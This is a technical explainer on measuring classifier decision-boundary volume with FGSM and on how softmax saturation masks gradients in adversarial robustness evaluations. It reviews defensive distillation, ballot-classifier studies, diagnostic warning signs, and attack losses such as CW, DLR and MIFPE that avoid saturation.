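With two pixels, the decision boundary is a curve, and its size is a length. With three it is a surface with an area. In general, the boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, and Burfitt and colleagues call its size its volume. Measuring this volume directly is impractical, so they measure a tube around the boundary that contains every point within a small distance ε. For a smooth boundary, a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives

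tube volume ≈ 2ε × boundary volume

The corrections depend on the boundary's curvature and start at order ε³, so they are negligible when ε is small. ReLU networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, which Weyl's formula doesn't strictly cover. Smooth surfaces can approximate such boundaries as closely as needed, and Burfitt and colleagues rely on this.

In the two-pixel network, the decision boundary has a length of 1.25 inside the unit square. A tube around it with an l2 radius of ε = 0.01 fills 2.5% of the square, so about 2,500 of 100,000 random points should land in the tube. Dividing 0.025 by the tube's width, 2ε, recovers the boundary's length of 1.25.

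For a deep network, researchers have to use FGSM to determine which points are in the tube. The estimate is the share of random points for which FGSM finds an adversarial example within ε. The sampling error does not grow with the number of pixels. Burfitt and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 points, the chance of a sampling error above 0.01 is about two in a billion. This calculation does not account for points in the tube that FGSM misses.

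Weyl's formula uses l2 distance, while FGSM uses l∞. Burfitt and colleagues argue that in high dimensions, the two distances to a randomly oriented flat boundary differ by a nearly constant factor, so the choice of distance doesn't affect comparisons between networks. Their theorem gives an average ratio of l2 to l∞ distance of about 0.8, which is impossible because l2 distance is never smaller than l∞ distance. The proof leaves out a factor of √n, where n is the number of pixel values, and the corrected ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 44.

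The argument still holds after the correction, because √n is the same for every network on a given dataset. But it assumes a random orientation. If one network relies on a few pixels and another uses them all, their ratios will differ.

### Three regions and the effect of dropout

Burfitt and colleagues define three measurements, which differ in where the random points come from:

- **The whole cube:** every possible image with pixel values between 0 and 1.
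- **Near training images:** boxes that extend a distance δ from each training image in every pixel.
- **Between classes:** similar boxes around 10,000 points close to the boundary. To find each point, they take two training images from different classes and repeatedly halve the segment between them.

They set δ to 0.2, except for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where they used 0.05. Each estimate used 100,000 random points.

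| Dataset | Network | Epochs without dropout | ε, whole cube | ε, near training images | ε, between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 100 (SGD) or 70 (Adam) | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 25 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 200 (SGD) or 50 (Adam) | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
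| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 50 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

SGD is gradient descent on small batches of images. The other networks all used Adam. The networks were small. The fully connected ones had one hidden layer of 100 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and three of 1,024 units for CIFAR-10. The convolutional ones had two or three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected hidden layer. All used ReLU units and a softmax output.

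Burfitt and colleagues varied the dropout rate in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate. Dropout is a technique for reducing overfitting that switches off a random share of units at each training step.

In the convolutional networks, the volume near training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with Adam, for example, the volume was smallest at a rate of 0.3 and accuracy peaked around 0.4. With SGD, the volume fell and accuracy rose over the whole range of dropout rates. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout, though only slightly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

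The fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern across datasets. On MNIST, accuracy was best at a dropout rate of about 0.1, close to the rate that gave the smallest volume around training images. The volume between classes fell with dropout under SGD but rose under Adam. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume near training images kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, Burfitt and colleagues match three small peaks in accuracy to three dips in the volume between classes, but they describe these results as noisy. The link between volume and accuracy is therefore much better supported for convolutional networks.

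Most of these comparisons also changed the length of training. The convolutional networks on MNIST with SGD, for instance, trained for 200 epochs without dropout and 50 more for every 0.1 of dropout, or 450 at a rate of 0.5. Longer training tends to raise margins, which could make FGSM miss more points and lower the estimated volume. But this can't explain every fall, because the fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST always trained for 100 epochs, and their volume near training images still fell as dropout increased.

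### What Burfitt and colleagues say about vanishing gradients

Burfitt and colleagues write that when points are sampled from the whole cube, FGSM "may also suffer from the problem of vanishing gradients", since most sampled points need not be near the data. They also object that the whole-cube volume includes parts of the boundary that have nothing to do with the classification task. They add the other two measurements for these reasons.

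They don't report how many points had a zero gradient. They also leave the whole-cube volumes out of their dropout results, which they attribute to measurement noise, not vanishing gradients. They chose the number of epochs so that training would stop around when training accuracy first reached its best value. Margins then had little time to keep growing, so the main experiments are not a strong test of overtrained networks.

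### Missed points make the boundary look smaller

A point counts towards the volume only if FGSM finds a change of class within ε. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can therefore be too low but not too high. Burfitt and colleagues expect a network with a smaller volume to be less complex and to generalise better, so attacks that miss a nearby boundary would make a network look simpler than it is.

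When a network saturates, the share of the tube that FGSM misses depends on the logit scale, which distorts comparisons between networks. In the two-pixel network, a tube with an l∞ radius of 0.01 fills 3.5% of the square. If the logits are 10,000 times as large and the software drops subnormals, FGSM gets a non-zero gradient only within about 0.0012 of the boundary, so the estimated share falls from 3.5% to 0.44%.

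A gradient that points in the wrong direction also lowers the estimate. Paiton and colleagues measured distances to the boundary in a growing number of directions around test images, starting with the closest. The distance grew most over the first few directions, which suggests that the boundary is especially close in only a few directions. A step of size ε in the wrong direction is therefore likely to miss it.

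Growing logits could thus make the estimated volume fall throughout training even if the boundary isn't becoming simpler. The boundary may also really become simpler. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) describes a classifier of cats and dogs whose boundary had blurry regions earlier in training, where the decision was ambiguous, but was nearly straight by the end, when training accuracy was 100%.

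Those pictures don't rely on input gradients, so a stalled attack can't explain them. They show predicted probabilities on a plane made from the two main components of the data. However, larger logits would sharpen the blurry regions even if the boundary stayed still, and the plane may miss complexity in other directions. The pictures are therefore only weak evidence that the full boundary becomes simpler.

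### How much of the tube could zero gradients hide?

Zero gradients lower the estimated volume only at points that are actually in the tube. Suppose a point is within an l∞ distance ε of the boundary, and let g be the largest l1 norm of the margin gradient on the straight line from the point to the boundary. The margin can fall by at most g per unit of distance, so at the starting point

m ≤ gε

This holds even if the margin is curved. Given the 32-bit limits on the margin, saturation can therefore make the gradient zero at a point in the tube only if g exceeds 87/ε, and can misdirect it only if g exceeds 16/ε.

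| Radius ε | Direction can be wrong only if g exceeds | Gradient can be zero only if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 53,000 | 290,000 |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 87,000 |
| 0.003 | 5,300 | 29,000 |
| 0.03 | 530 | 2,900 |

The first three radii are typical of Burfitt and colleagues' settings. We estimated earlier that g is about 1,000 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At that value, no point in a tube of radius 0.001 has a margin above 1, so FGSM gets an accurate gradient at every point in the tube.

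Reaching a g of 87,000 would take logits almost 90 times as large. Defensive distillation at a temperature of 100 could do that, but longer training alone probably couldn't, because margins grow only logarithmically. Even the MNIST network that Lyu and Li trained with special methods until its margins exceeded 2,000 might fall short. If its images were 0.1 from the boundary, the average slope between them and the boundary would be about 20,000, which is enough to misdirect the gradient at a radius of 0.001 but not to make it zero. The slope could be steeper close to the boundary, though.

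A volume estimate can be accurate even if the gradient is zero at many random points. FGSM should find nothing at a point outside the tube, so a zero gradient there gives the right answer. Depending on where the boundary lies in the cube, nearly all random points may be outside the tube.

Boundary volume measured over the whole input cube can differ enormously between networks for reasons unrelated to saturation. For example, suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has a margin gradient with 3,072 entries of equal size. The signed l∞ distances of random points from its boundary then have a standard deviation of only 0.005. If the boundary passes through the uniform mid-grey image, about 15% of random points lie within 0.001 of it. If the boundary is 0.05 away from mid-grey, practically none of 100,000 random points do, and the correct estimate is zero whatever the gradients are.

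Saturation is less of a problem when sampling between classes, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. In the same linear example, a random point in a box with δ = 0.2 around a boundary point is typically about 0.002 from the boundary, so with g = 1,000 its margin is only about 2.

The attack can still fail for other reasons. If the hidden units make the logits flat, the gradient can be zero at any margin, including at points inside the tube. FGSM can also miss because the boundary curves. Saturation becomes a more realistic concern with a wider tube. At a radius of 0.03, close to the 8/255 that attacks on CIFAR-10 often use, a g of 1,000 is enough to make the direction unreliable.

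Burfitt and colleagues measured the boundary volume of ten MNIST networks over a range of radii. The volumes for the whole cube and between classes grew more slowly at large radii. They had expected this because FGSM becomes less accurate with distance. Saturation could contribute to the slower growth, but so could any curvature that a single straight step fails to follow.

### How the attack code computes the loss

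The limit of 87 applies when the software computes the loss from logits. If Keras computes it from clipped probabilities instead, the gradient is exactly zero above a margin of about 16. Zero gradients could then make an attack miss boundary points within a radius of 0.001 once g exceeds about 16,000, rather than 87,000. That is still about 16 times the plausible value for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

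This matters for Burfitt and colleagues' results because their networks end in a softmax and their released code uses TensorFlow, the deep learning library on which Keras often runs. The usual recipe leaves the choice to Keras. For example, TensorFlow's *使用 FGSM 的对抗样本*, the Chinese version of its FGSM tutorial, uses the cross-entropy loss with its default settings, which are meant for probabilities.

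In the Keras source code on Gitea, the loss function does not clip the probabilities if the logits are still attached to the softmax output. Otherwise, it checks whether a softmax operation produced the probabilities, but only when TensorFlow compiles the calculation into a graph. If TensorFlow runs the operations one by one and the attack code has modified the probabilities after the softmax, both checks fail and the loss function clips them. Whether clipping occurs also depends on the Keras version, because hertschuh changed the Softmax layer.

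To check whether zero gradients affected the published volumes, one can first find the loss function in the released code, which determines whether the limit is 16 or 87. One can then count the sampled points with margins above that limit and measure how steeply the margin changes near the boundary. A high count would matter only if the slope were also steep enough to put some of those points inside the tube.

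## Defended and undefended networks that only appear robust

A vanishing gradient can make a network look robust even when its decision boundary is close to the input. Researchers first noticed this while testing defences, which are ways of training or modifying a network so that attacks fail, but it can also happen in undefended networks.

### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. The classifier's predictions change in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can find them by training a second network to imitate the classifier's predictions and attacking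 that network instead, since images that fool the second network often fool the original too.

Gradient masking can also be unintentional. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses the term for numerical difficulties, whether or not the network's designer knows about them. CLEVER is a score meant to give a lower bound on the size of the change needed to fool a network. Masked gradients can push the score above that size, so it isn't a lower bound.

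Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. They used a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and described three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a step that has no derivative or because of numerical instability.
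- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence uses randomness.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output, which acts like one very deep network.

A saturated softmax doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its gradient vanishes, but the scheme puts numerical instability under shattered gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes vanishing gradients more broadly as gradients too small for an attack to use, which includes saturation. The cause determines how to repair the attack, so it matters more than the name.

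A masked gradient can also be large. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an existing ImageNet classifier trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. The average length of its gradient was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard version of the same network. But the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient was a poor guide to the loss farther away. A one-step attack on the network itself produced an error rate of 27%, while images made by attacking a different network produced 36%.

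### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation saturates the softmax by design, although its inventors explained its effect differently. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then trains a second network of the same architecture on the first one's probabilities, again dividing the logits by T. The defender then uses the second network without the division. At T = 100, a margin of 5 during training becomes 500 in use, which is far too large for a non-zero gradient in 32-bit arithmetic.

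Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tested the method with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They tried to turn 100 images from each dataset into each of the nine other classes, changing at most 112 pixel values. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
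|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at a temperature of 1 made little difference, so most of the effect came from the temperature.

The researchers also measured the gradient of the CIFAR-10 network's output probabilities with respect to the input for 10,000 test images. The average size of this gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 images at T = 100. They concluded that distillation had made the network smoother. However, saturation can make the probabilities flat even where the logits are still steep.

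Their estimate of robustness had the same weakness because it relied on the attack. On MNIST, the average share of pixels the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The limit of 112 pixels is 14.3% of an MNIST image, so the second figure is probably close to the point where the attack stopped, and is weak evidence of where the boundary lies.

For comparison, they trained an MNIST network with smoothed labels instead of distillation, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They thought distillation worked better because its labels carry information about which classes resemble each other. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, later trained a single network at high temperature, without labels from a first network. It resisted attacks about as well as a fully distilled one, which suggests the extra information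 was unnecessary. Saturation explains both results, since label smoothing limits the growth of the logits and a high training temperature increases it.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and changing how the attack chose pixels. On a network distilled at T = 100, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on a network without distillation. They had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to attack.

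One version of the few-pixel attack also fails on distilled networks, for a reason unrelated to vanishing gradients. It uses the logits directly, which avoids saturation, but it gives every logit equal weight, including those of classes with almost no chance of winning. It can therefore reject a useful pixel because changing that pixel would also raise an irrelevant logit, and larger logits make this worse.

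Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks, which found adversarial examples at only moderately larger distances after distillation. For a randomly chosen target class, the average l2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have moved the boundary somewhat farther away, but far less than the failure of the earlier attacks suggested.

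#### Targeted attacks and substitutes

Katzir and Elovici also distilled a network that distinguished two MNIST digits. At T = 30, its logits were about 15 times as large as those of an ordinary network. Untargeted FGSM failed on most images, but targeted FGSM succeeded. Yu and colleagues' analysis of the phases of an attack predicts this result, since only the untargeted attack starts with a vanishing gradient.

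Carlini and Wagner, however, had reported that older targeted attacks failed on distilled networks. The difference may come from how the attacks were implemented. When the softmax saturates, the gradient of every output probability vanishes, including the target's, so an attack that uses the probabilities can stall. A cross-entropy loss computed directly from the logits keeps a full-sized gradient for the target class.

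Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation can protect completely against untargeted attacks, but this holds only for attacks that rely on the labelled class's cross-entropy or probability. Papernot and colleagues had already fooled distilled MNIST networks in 2016 by running untargeted FGSM on an undistilled substitute. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the distilled networks, but the images they generated on the substitute fooled those networks at all three temperatures they tried (5, 10 and 100).

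### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found zero gradients in undefended networks that classify bubbles on paper ballots as filled in or not. As far as the researchers know, no election uses these particular models.

They trained the models on two main sets of greyscale images, each 40 by 50 pixels. Gray-B contains 42,679 blank and filled bubbles. Gray-C adds 423,703 artificial marks, called swatches, that lie close to the borderline between marked and unmarked. The six models were:

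- a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters
- SimpleCNN, a convolutional network with about 29,000 parameters
- the larger convolutional networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16
- the vision transformers CaiT and Twins, each with about 56 million parameters

Gray-B is an easy dataset. Every model trained on it classified at least 99.98% of its validation images correctly.

For three of the models, Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the model had classified correctly. They counted the images for which every entry of the first gradient was exactly zero:

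| Model | Training data | Filled, out of 500 | Blank, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Gray-B | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-B | 500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-B | 500 | 500 |
| SVM | Gray-C | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-C | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-C | 23 | 156 |

They then attacked all six models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They ran it once with cross-entropy and once with a loss based on the difference between the two logits. The table gives robust accuracy for the five cases where the losses disagreed most:

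| Model and training data | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Logits | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| | Logits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| | Logits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0 |
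| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| | Logits | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0 | 0.453 |
| | Logits | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 255/255, the attack can turn a filled bubble into any image, including a blank one, so the true robust accuracy is 0. With cross-entropy, ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B still had a measured robust accuracy of 1.000.

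SimpleCNN's robust accuracy under cross-entropy closely matched the share of test images with zero gradients. Filled bubbles made up half of the test images, and nearly all of them had zero gradients, while none of the blank ones did. Robust accuracy levelled off at about one half.

The two losses gave almost identical results for the SVM, CaiT and VGG-16 trained on Gray-B. Both also gave 1.000 for ResNet-20 on Gray-B at ε = 4/255. A zero gradient does not distort the result when the decision boundary lies farther away than the attack is allowed to move the input.

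### The two published logit pairs

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the softmax by working through two similar-looking swatches, A and B, both labelled as marks. ResNet-20 gave them these logits:

| Swatch | Mark | Non-mark | Margin | Probability of non-mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.218 | −48.582 | 97.8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| B | 18.516 | −18.059 | 36.6 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

They observed a zero gradient for A and a non-zero one for B.

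For A, they write that the small probability underflows to zero. But it is about 240 times the smallest subnormal number they give, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a 32-bit calculation can store it, though with reduced precision. It becomes zero if the hardware or software drops subnormals, or if a later step, such as averaging the loss over a large batch, makes it even smaller.

For B, the gradient is non-zero but incomplete, because absorption has removed the labelled class's term. Mahmood and colleagues report the probability of "mark" as 0.9999999, but a 32-bit calculation would give 1. They checked their results in Octave, mathematical software that uses 64 bits by default. With 64 bits, absorption begins only at a margin of 36.7, so a calculation of B gives a value just below 1, which may explain the reported figure.

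Losing this term may do less harm in a two-class network than in one with many classes. Cross-entropy training pushes the two logits in exactly opposite directions, and in both pairs in the table, one logit is nearly the negative of the other. If their gradients are also nearly opposite, the remaining term still points in roughly the right direction.

Mahmood and colleagues suggest that TensorFloat-32 makes zero gradients more common. This faster format, which PyTorch uses for convolutions on recent Nvidia processors, stores fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers but has the same number of exponent bits, so it reduces precision without making underflow start much earlier. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit arithmetic. It would give a non-zero gradient for A, since 64-bit numbers underflow only at margins above 700, but the labelled class's term would still round to zero at a margin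 of 97.8.

### Training length and earlier reports

The ballot study shows that a network can saturate without a defence, but not that saturation grows with training, because Mahmood and colleagues did not compare different numbers of epochs for the same model and data. ResNet-20 had far more zero gradients after 20 epochs on Gray-B than after 300 on Gray-C, but the learning rate also differed, at 0.1 for Gray-B and 0.0005 for Gray-C, so these runs can't isolate the effect of training length.

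The difficulty of the data may explain part of the difference. ResNet-20 classified 99.96% of the Gray-B training images correctly, compared with 98.96% for Gray-C, and misclassified training images limit the growth of the logits. Twins also trained for 300 epochs but, unlike the ResNet-20 and SimpleCNN runs, used weight decay. Its results with the two losses were mostly close.

A few misclassified images can raise a network's average gradient while the gradients for most other images vanish. The idea that longer training shrinks gradients is therefore compatible with the original distillation experiments, even though Papernot and colleagues wrote that gradients grow when a network overfits and recommended early stopping. They gave no measurements by epoch.

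Mahmood and colleagues believe that they were the first to observe zero gradients in classifiers without a defence. Earlier work came close:

- In 2015, the undistilled CIFAR-10 network already had 8 test images with average gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰.
- In 2020, *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* reported vanished gradients, though not necessarily zero ones, for most CIFAR-10 and MNIST test images in ordinary networks.
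- *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes gradient masking in binarised networks, which store numbers in very low precision. The cause there may not be saturation.

Vanishing gradients in undefended networks were therefore known before 2025. Mahmood and colleagues may still have been the first to count gradients of exactly zero in such networks and show how much these zeros inflate robust accuracy.

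### Warning signs

Counting zero gradients is the most direct test for saturation and takes one gradient calculation per image. The count misses gradients that have lost only the labelled class's term. SimpleCNN trained on Gray-B had no zero gradients on the 500 images of blank bubbles, but the average probability it gave to the wrong class was 1.4 × 10⁻²¹. An average that low requires every image to have a margin above 38, well past the 32-bit limit of 16.6. Counting margins above 16.6 would have flagged them all. Neither count would detect the sharply curved loss that Tramèr and colleagues found.

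Robust accuracy should reach zero when the attack can change the image without limit. Mahmood and colleagues take this test from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Athalye and others. ResNet-20 and SimpleCNN clearly failed it with cross-entropy. But passing the test doesn't mean that the attack works well with smaller perturbations. Twins trained on Gray-C had a robust accuracy of 0 at ε = 255/255 with either loss, but at ε = 4/255 their robust accuracy was 0.243 with cross-entropy and 0.011 with the logit loss.

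**Robust accuracy that rises or stays flat as ε grows.** A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise with ε. Yet under APGD with cross-entropy, measured robust accuracy on Gray-C rose from 0.168 to 0.647 for ResNet-20 and from 0 to 0.453 for VGG-16. APGD takes longer steps when ε is larger, and some of these may have moved images to points where the network was again extremely confident in the label. Mahmood and colleagues did not test this explanation. Ordinary PGD gave the same ResNet-20 a robust accuracy of 0.166 at every ε from 4/255 to 255/255, which is also suspicious.

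Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones among five signs of gradient masking. On ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, FGSM reduced robust accuracy to 0 at ε = 255/255, while PGD and APGD left it at 1.000. This is puzzling because FGSM should also have no effect if all the gradients are zero. FGSM's results nearly matched those of APGD with the logit loss at every ε, so it must have had usable gradients. A different batch size or treatment of subnormals could be responsible, but the paper gives no explanation. If the gradient is zero in every run, FGSM and PGD both fail and this sign does not appear.

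**Attacks that do better without the network's gradient.** Attacks using substitute networks exposed the masking in distilled networks. Papernot and colleagues also found masking in an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. At an attack size of 0.3, FGSM fooled the network 10% of the time using its own gradient and 39% using a substitute's. Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within ε of an image. If this finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not, the gradient attack is failing. Finding none proves little, because the space has thousands of dimensions. Mahmood and colleagues did not try any gradient-free attacks on the ballot classifiers.

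A network that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a conclusive test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that passed all five checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from gradient masking.

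*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several graded measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients. These suit saturation, which can affect only some images. For instance, ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C had zero gradients on 179 of the 1,000 bubbles. The zero-gradient check in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, which also works image by image, would flag those 179.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) names softmax saturation as one cause of zero loss and zero gradients. It reports that two existing tests would have exposed gradient masking in the defence it examines. One is to plot the loss around an image. For that defence, the plot was full of spikes and became much smoother with the randomness turned off. A saturated network would instead show a flat area where the loss is zero. Plotting the logit margin over the same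 area would show whether the logits are also flat or still slope towards a boundary that the loss does not reveal.

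## Attack losses that do not saturate

An attack can avoid a saturated softmax by using a loss that has no softmax, or by shrinking the logits before computing the usual loss. On a badly saturated network, this can lower measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. On most networks trained to resist attacks, the difference is less than three points.

### 64-bit arithmetic

Running the same attack in 64-bit precision does not change the loss function, so any difference from the 32-bit result must come from rounding. The attack needs about twice the memory, and many graphics cards are much slower in 64 bits. The fix is also limited, because even 64-bit code rounds the labelled class's term to zero at a margin of 50.

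A version that takes less compute converts only the logits to 64 bits. The softmax then keeps the labelled class's term up to a margin of 36.7 instead of 16.6. But the derivatives return to 32 bits during backpropagation, so they still underflow at a margin of about 87 or 103.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

An attacker can divide a trained network's logits z by a positive constant D and compute the cross-entropy of z/D. The division adds negligible computation and does not change the decision boundary.

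In the best-known demonstration, Croce and Hein (2020) divided a CIFAR-10 network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which reduced the share of zero gradients and made PGD effective again. The network had been trained with neural level sets, a defence that trains a network to keep its decision boundary away from the training images.

Their results on the full test set show that the attack had stalled before the division. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 78.94%. This robust accuracy was identical at each of three step sizes, with and without momentum, which would be unlikely if the attack were changing most of the images.

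D is hard to choose because it also determines the weight of each wrong class j in the gradient, which is proportional to exp(zⱼ/D). If D is very large, all the wrong classes have almost equal weight, including those the attack has no chance of reaching. If D is small, only the wrong class with the largest logit matters, and rounding errors eventually return.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found a network that needed larger logits, not smaller ones. The defence they tested, GAIRAT, gives more weight in training to images near the boundary. They multiplied the logits by 10 and ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, then compared the results with the published figures for the original logits:

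| Training method | Robust accuracy, original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |

If GAIRAT's logits are small, multiplying them may have focused the attack on the strongest wrong class, whereas the original attack was spread over all the wrong classes. This is more likely than Hitaj and colleagues' explanation that the multiplication restored a masked gradient, because larger logits make saturation worse and PGD ignores the gradient's size. For the other two networks, the multiplication probably pushed many margins past the rounding limits. Hitaj and colleagues had to search for the factor of 10, which they acknowledge is a weakness of the method.

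In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show the same sensitivity in a network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. PGD's results changed markedly when they multiplied the network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Their own attack replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the last hidden layer's output and that class's weights. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the softmax can't saturate unless the attacker multiplies them by a large constant. However, the cosines ignore the bias terms and the lengths of the weight vectors, so the class with the largest cosine is not always the predicted class, and the attack may move inputs toward a boundary slightly different from the network's.

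### The logit margin

Carlini and Wagner's alternative leaves out the softmax altogether. In the form now common in PGD, the attack maximises

CW = max(zⱼ over j ≠ y) − z_y

which is minus the logit margin. Its gradient is −∇ₓm, with no factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. It costs the same as cross-entropy, and its value has a direct meaning, since it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input.

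The length of this gradient still depends on the logit scale. This does not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs or divides the gradient by its length, but an attack that adds the raw gradient to the image needs a different step size for each network. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough scale could in principle mask this gradient too.

A more practical weakness is that the loss includes only the highest-scoring wrong class. When the top two wrong classes have similar scores, their order can change from step to step, so the attack keeps changing direction.

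### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to be independent of the logit scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max(zⱼ over j ≠ y)) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits. The loss stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant, because the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. It also stays the same when a constant is added to all the logits, because the differences between them don't change. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

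DLR needs a third logit, so it is undefined for two-class networks such as the ballot classifiers. Dividing by the gap between the top two logits instead would not help, because with two classes that gap equals the margin up to sign, so the ratio would always be −1 or 1.

The denominator can also distort the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image, the derivative of DLR with respect to the labelled class's logit is

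−(z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)²

The derivative for the labelled class is zero when the second and third logits are equal. The attack then raises one wrong class's logit and lowers another's, with no gradient pushing the labelled class's logit down. With logits of 50, 0 and −1, the derivative for the labelled class is only about 2% as large as the derivative for the second class.

This may explain why DLR did worse than the logit margin on the neural level sets network. Using PGD with its smallest step size and no momentum, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 57.45% with DLR and 40.37% with the logit margin. But DLR did slightly better on average across all 43 networks trained to resist l∞ attacks. On those networks, APGD, their attack that adjusts its step size, left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR.

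There is also a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes. Croce and Hein run the attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring incorrect classes, so it takes nine times as much computation as a single untargeted run.

### Rescaling by the current margin

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but replaced the fixed divisor with one that changes for every image and every step. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), is

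MIFPE = CE(T · z/Δ, y), with T = 1

where Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits. The rescaled gap is always 1, so the softmax can't saturate, however large the original logits are.

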